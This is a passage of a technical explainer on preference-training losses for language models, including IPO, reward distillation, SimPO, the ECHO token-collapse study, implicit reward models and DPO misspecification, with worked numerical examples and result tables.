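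Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Moderate falls are common in preference training and are not necessarily harmful. The results of Fisch and colleagues show what the DPO loss permits rather than what it usually produces, because real language models share weights across answers and usually train for only a few passes over the data.

### Giving the gap a target

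Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = ( log(π(c|x)/ρ(c|x)) − log(π(d|x)/ρ(d|x)) − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops widening the gap once the probability of c relative to d has grown by a factor of about 150. Unanimous labels no longer push the gap toward infinity.

IPO also has a different underlying reward, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as the average chance that an answer beats one from the starting model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on which answers are used for comparison. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If most of the comparison answers are C, IPO gives B a higher reward than A, although people prefer A to B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the source of the compared answers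 as a separate influence on IPO's best policy, alongside the preferences and the starting model.

A fixed target can also leave the ranking wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to whatever preference the starting model had. If that model made d 1,000 times as likely as c, a 150-fold gain for c still leaves d about seven times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves. The policies that gave c 90% and 0.1% would have the same IPO loss too.

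Fisch and colleagues found another odd effect, which is that IPO can shrink the gap between two answers when it gets an extra preference that agrees with the others. If labellers prefer B to A and C to B, IPO aims for a gap of 5 in each pair, which puts C 10 above A. If labellers also prefer C to A, IPO aims for 5 in that pair too, and the gap between C and A shrinks to 6.7.

Their own remedy brings the reward model back. They train one on the preferences, then train the policy to match its gaps by minimising

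( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · log(π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)) + β · log(π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)) )²

Distillation sets the policy's target from a reward model's scores. The scores are finite, so the target is finite too, and it can be larger for a strong preference than for a weak one. The policy still learns from stored text without reinforcement learning.

To test this, they trained a reward model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, treated it as the true reward and relabelled the data with it. This reward model somewhat favoured longer summaries. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distilled policies earned more true reward than the policies trained with DPO and IPO, and the best results generally came from distilling five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different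 length bias. When the longer summary usually won, distilling a single reward model worked best.

The five-model method depended on knowing that length was the misleading feature. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training did not improve results. On a dataset of helpful replies with no added bias, the policy distilled from five models did only slightly better than DPO, beating its starting model 65.8% of the time compared with 64.2%.

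### Excellent ranking and one repeated word

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a severe case of likelihood displacement. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be. The loss trained the model to pick the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. It scored each answer by its average log-probability per token and did not use the starting model.

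On 600 new lists, the trained model gave the best answer the highest score 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, and almost all of it repeated "textt", a fragment the original model ranked far down its vocabulary.

At each position, a language model converts its hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Training had moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, in both preferred and rejected answers. This shift raised the score of "textt" everywhere, which lowered the probability of the words in both kinds of answer.

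If the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.5, a shift that lowers both by 40 gives −41.0 and −41.5. The gap is still 0.5, and the loss depends only on the gap, so the loss doesn't change. In four collapsed runs, the shift lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap by only 0.2 to 2.7 in an average list.

Several interventions show that the shift causes the collapse:

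- Adding it to the original model's hidden states made the model repeat the token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not.
- When Li and colleagues hid the shift from the part of the loss that scores rejected answers, the Llama 2 model did not collapse.
- Subtracting half of the shift's effect while the collapsed model generated text reduced the share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts from 100% to 0%.

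Removing only the part of the shift that favoured the repeated token did not help, because the model collapsed onto another token instead.

Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed within six times the standard training budget. Twelve settled on a single token, and two cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, two had trained for only three times the standard budget.

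These results come from a loss that needs a very large gap before its gradient fades, though. The gradient of a logistic loss is close to zero once the scaled gap reaches 5. With β = 0.12 and scores averaged per token, that means a gap of 5/0.12, or about 42 per token. The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 behind the original model's first choice, so a change of that size can make them the first choice. DPO instead sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. With β = 0.1, its gradient is close to zero at a total gap of 5/0.1 = 50, which is about 0.3 per token for answers averaging 182 tokens.

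SimPO, another popular direct method, falls between the two. Its loss is

−log σ( β · (average log π of c − average log π of d) − γ )

where the averages are per token and γ is a margin that the preferred answer has to exceed. Li and colleagues compared these losses on the UltraFeedback comparisons. In the table, "adapter" means that they trained a small set of added weights, and the last column shows how often a separate reward model preferred the result to the model that training started from. The runs use Llama 2 unless the table names another model.

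| Loss and setting | Budget | Gap per token where training nearly stops | Repetitive or nearly empty text | Preferred to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, adapter | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same, measured against the starting model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, adapter | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, adapter | 3× | 2.4 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all weights | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
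| SimPO, all weights, Llama 3.1 | 3× | 2.4 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, instruction-trained Llama 3 | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, instruction-trained Llama 3 | 3× | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO did not collapse. It also produced a shared shift, but a weaker one that did not favour any particular token. The small gap per token is a better explanation for DPO's stability than the inclusion of the starting model in the loss, which did not prevent the per-token loss from collapsing.

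Models trained with SimPO collapsed only at three times the normal training budget. Their text was already poor at the normal budget, with strings of unrelated words that repetition checks missed. Most of these runs started from models without instruction training, which is not how developers normally use SimPO. When Li and colleagues applied the official recipe to an instruction-trained model, it worked well at the normal budget, and tripling the budget made the text worse but did not cause a collapse.

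Across 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to produce text that the separate reward model scored lower, with a correlation of −0.78. The runs used different losses, and the correlation arises partly because the most forceful losses led to both accurate ranking and worse text. The correlation is still a strong reason not to choose a checkpoint by ranking accuracy alone.

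Hiding the shift from the loss and penalising its size or its effect on the vocabulary prevented collapse in four models at up to three times the standard budget. The models still ranked 94 to 96% of new pairs correctly. Three existing remedies that support the absolute probabilities of answers left 71 to 81% of the displaced probability on one token. Most settings were tested with one seed, so the exact budget at which a model collapses is uncertain.

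### How implicit rewards handle new wording

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model by scoring answers with its implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this implicit reward model with an ordinary, explicit one. Both started from the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss.

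In a small test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

An explicit reward model scores the hidden state, which is similar for "Yes" and "Sure", whereas an implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words. Raising the probability of "Yes" at one position takes probability from other words, including "Sure", so training can lower the reward of an answer that means the same thing.

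The difference was smaller in realistic tests, which averaged six language models with three seeds each.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
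| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did clearly worse than explicit reward models when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Implicit rewards trained on chat data did better than explicit models on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Explicit models also produced wider gaps between scores relative to their overall spread, which helps reinforcement learning make progress.

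Implicit reward models can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them, which counts against a common explanation for their weakness, that they have to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but could not produce a single correct route.

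### Direct training for control tasks

Contrastive preference learning applies the idea behind DPO to robots and other agents that act over many steps. It uses the regret model of preference, in which people favour the clip whose actions have the larger total advantage. If the agent's objective includes a bonus of strength α for acting randomly, the best policy satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α · log π(a|s)

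where A\* is the version of the advantage that includes this bonus. The loss for a preferred clip A and a rejected clip B is therefore

−log σ( α · Σ log π(a|s) over A − α · Σ log π(a|s) over B )

and the policy can learn from recorded clips without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Training the policy directly on preferences removes the constant offset that made some agents circle forever or head for the nearest exit. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so training cannot raise every action's advantage by the same amount. But the loss still depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. If one clip in a pair is always preferred, the loss has no finite optimum, and both clips can become improbable while actions that appear in neither become likely. The method also assumes that people judge clips by regret. If they judge by total reward instead, the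 learned policy may not be optimal.

### When the assumptions behind DPO fail

Like ordinary reward models, DPO assumes that a single score for each answer can explain the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from this assumption. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and 88% should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no set of scores fits, even though the majority choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third. Neither a larger network nor a separate Bradley-Terry reward model can remove this error.

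Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that a low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking, either for DPO or for a reward model. Their worst case is a dataset with one pair of answers so similar that every available model scores them almost equally. A model that gives both the same score then has nearly the lowest possible loss but doesn't rank them correctly. They recommend requiring a minimum gap between the scores that grows with the difference in meaning between the answers. Policies trained this way won 58.5% of direct comparisons.

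Some failures are specific to DPO. A real language model cannot represent every set of probabilities, so the true reward may not correspond to any policy it can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a policy worse, even with unlimited, accurate preference data.

In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to make A more likely than C, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely. With β = 1, θ ends near 1, the probability of B falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops to 0.85. If most comparisons were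 between A and B, DPO would lower θ instead, making B more likely.

Ordinary RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ no matter which pairs were most common, because it calculates how changing θ affects the average reward of all three answers. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training answer, so that the policy doesn't have to fit every preference alone. A penalty keeps these numbers from accounting for reward differences that the policy could act on.

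After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 39% of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 32% after IPO, 27% after DPO and 25% before training. AuxDPO's improvement over DPO is large, although a knowledge test only indirectly measures how well a model learned people's preferences.
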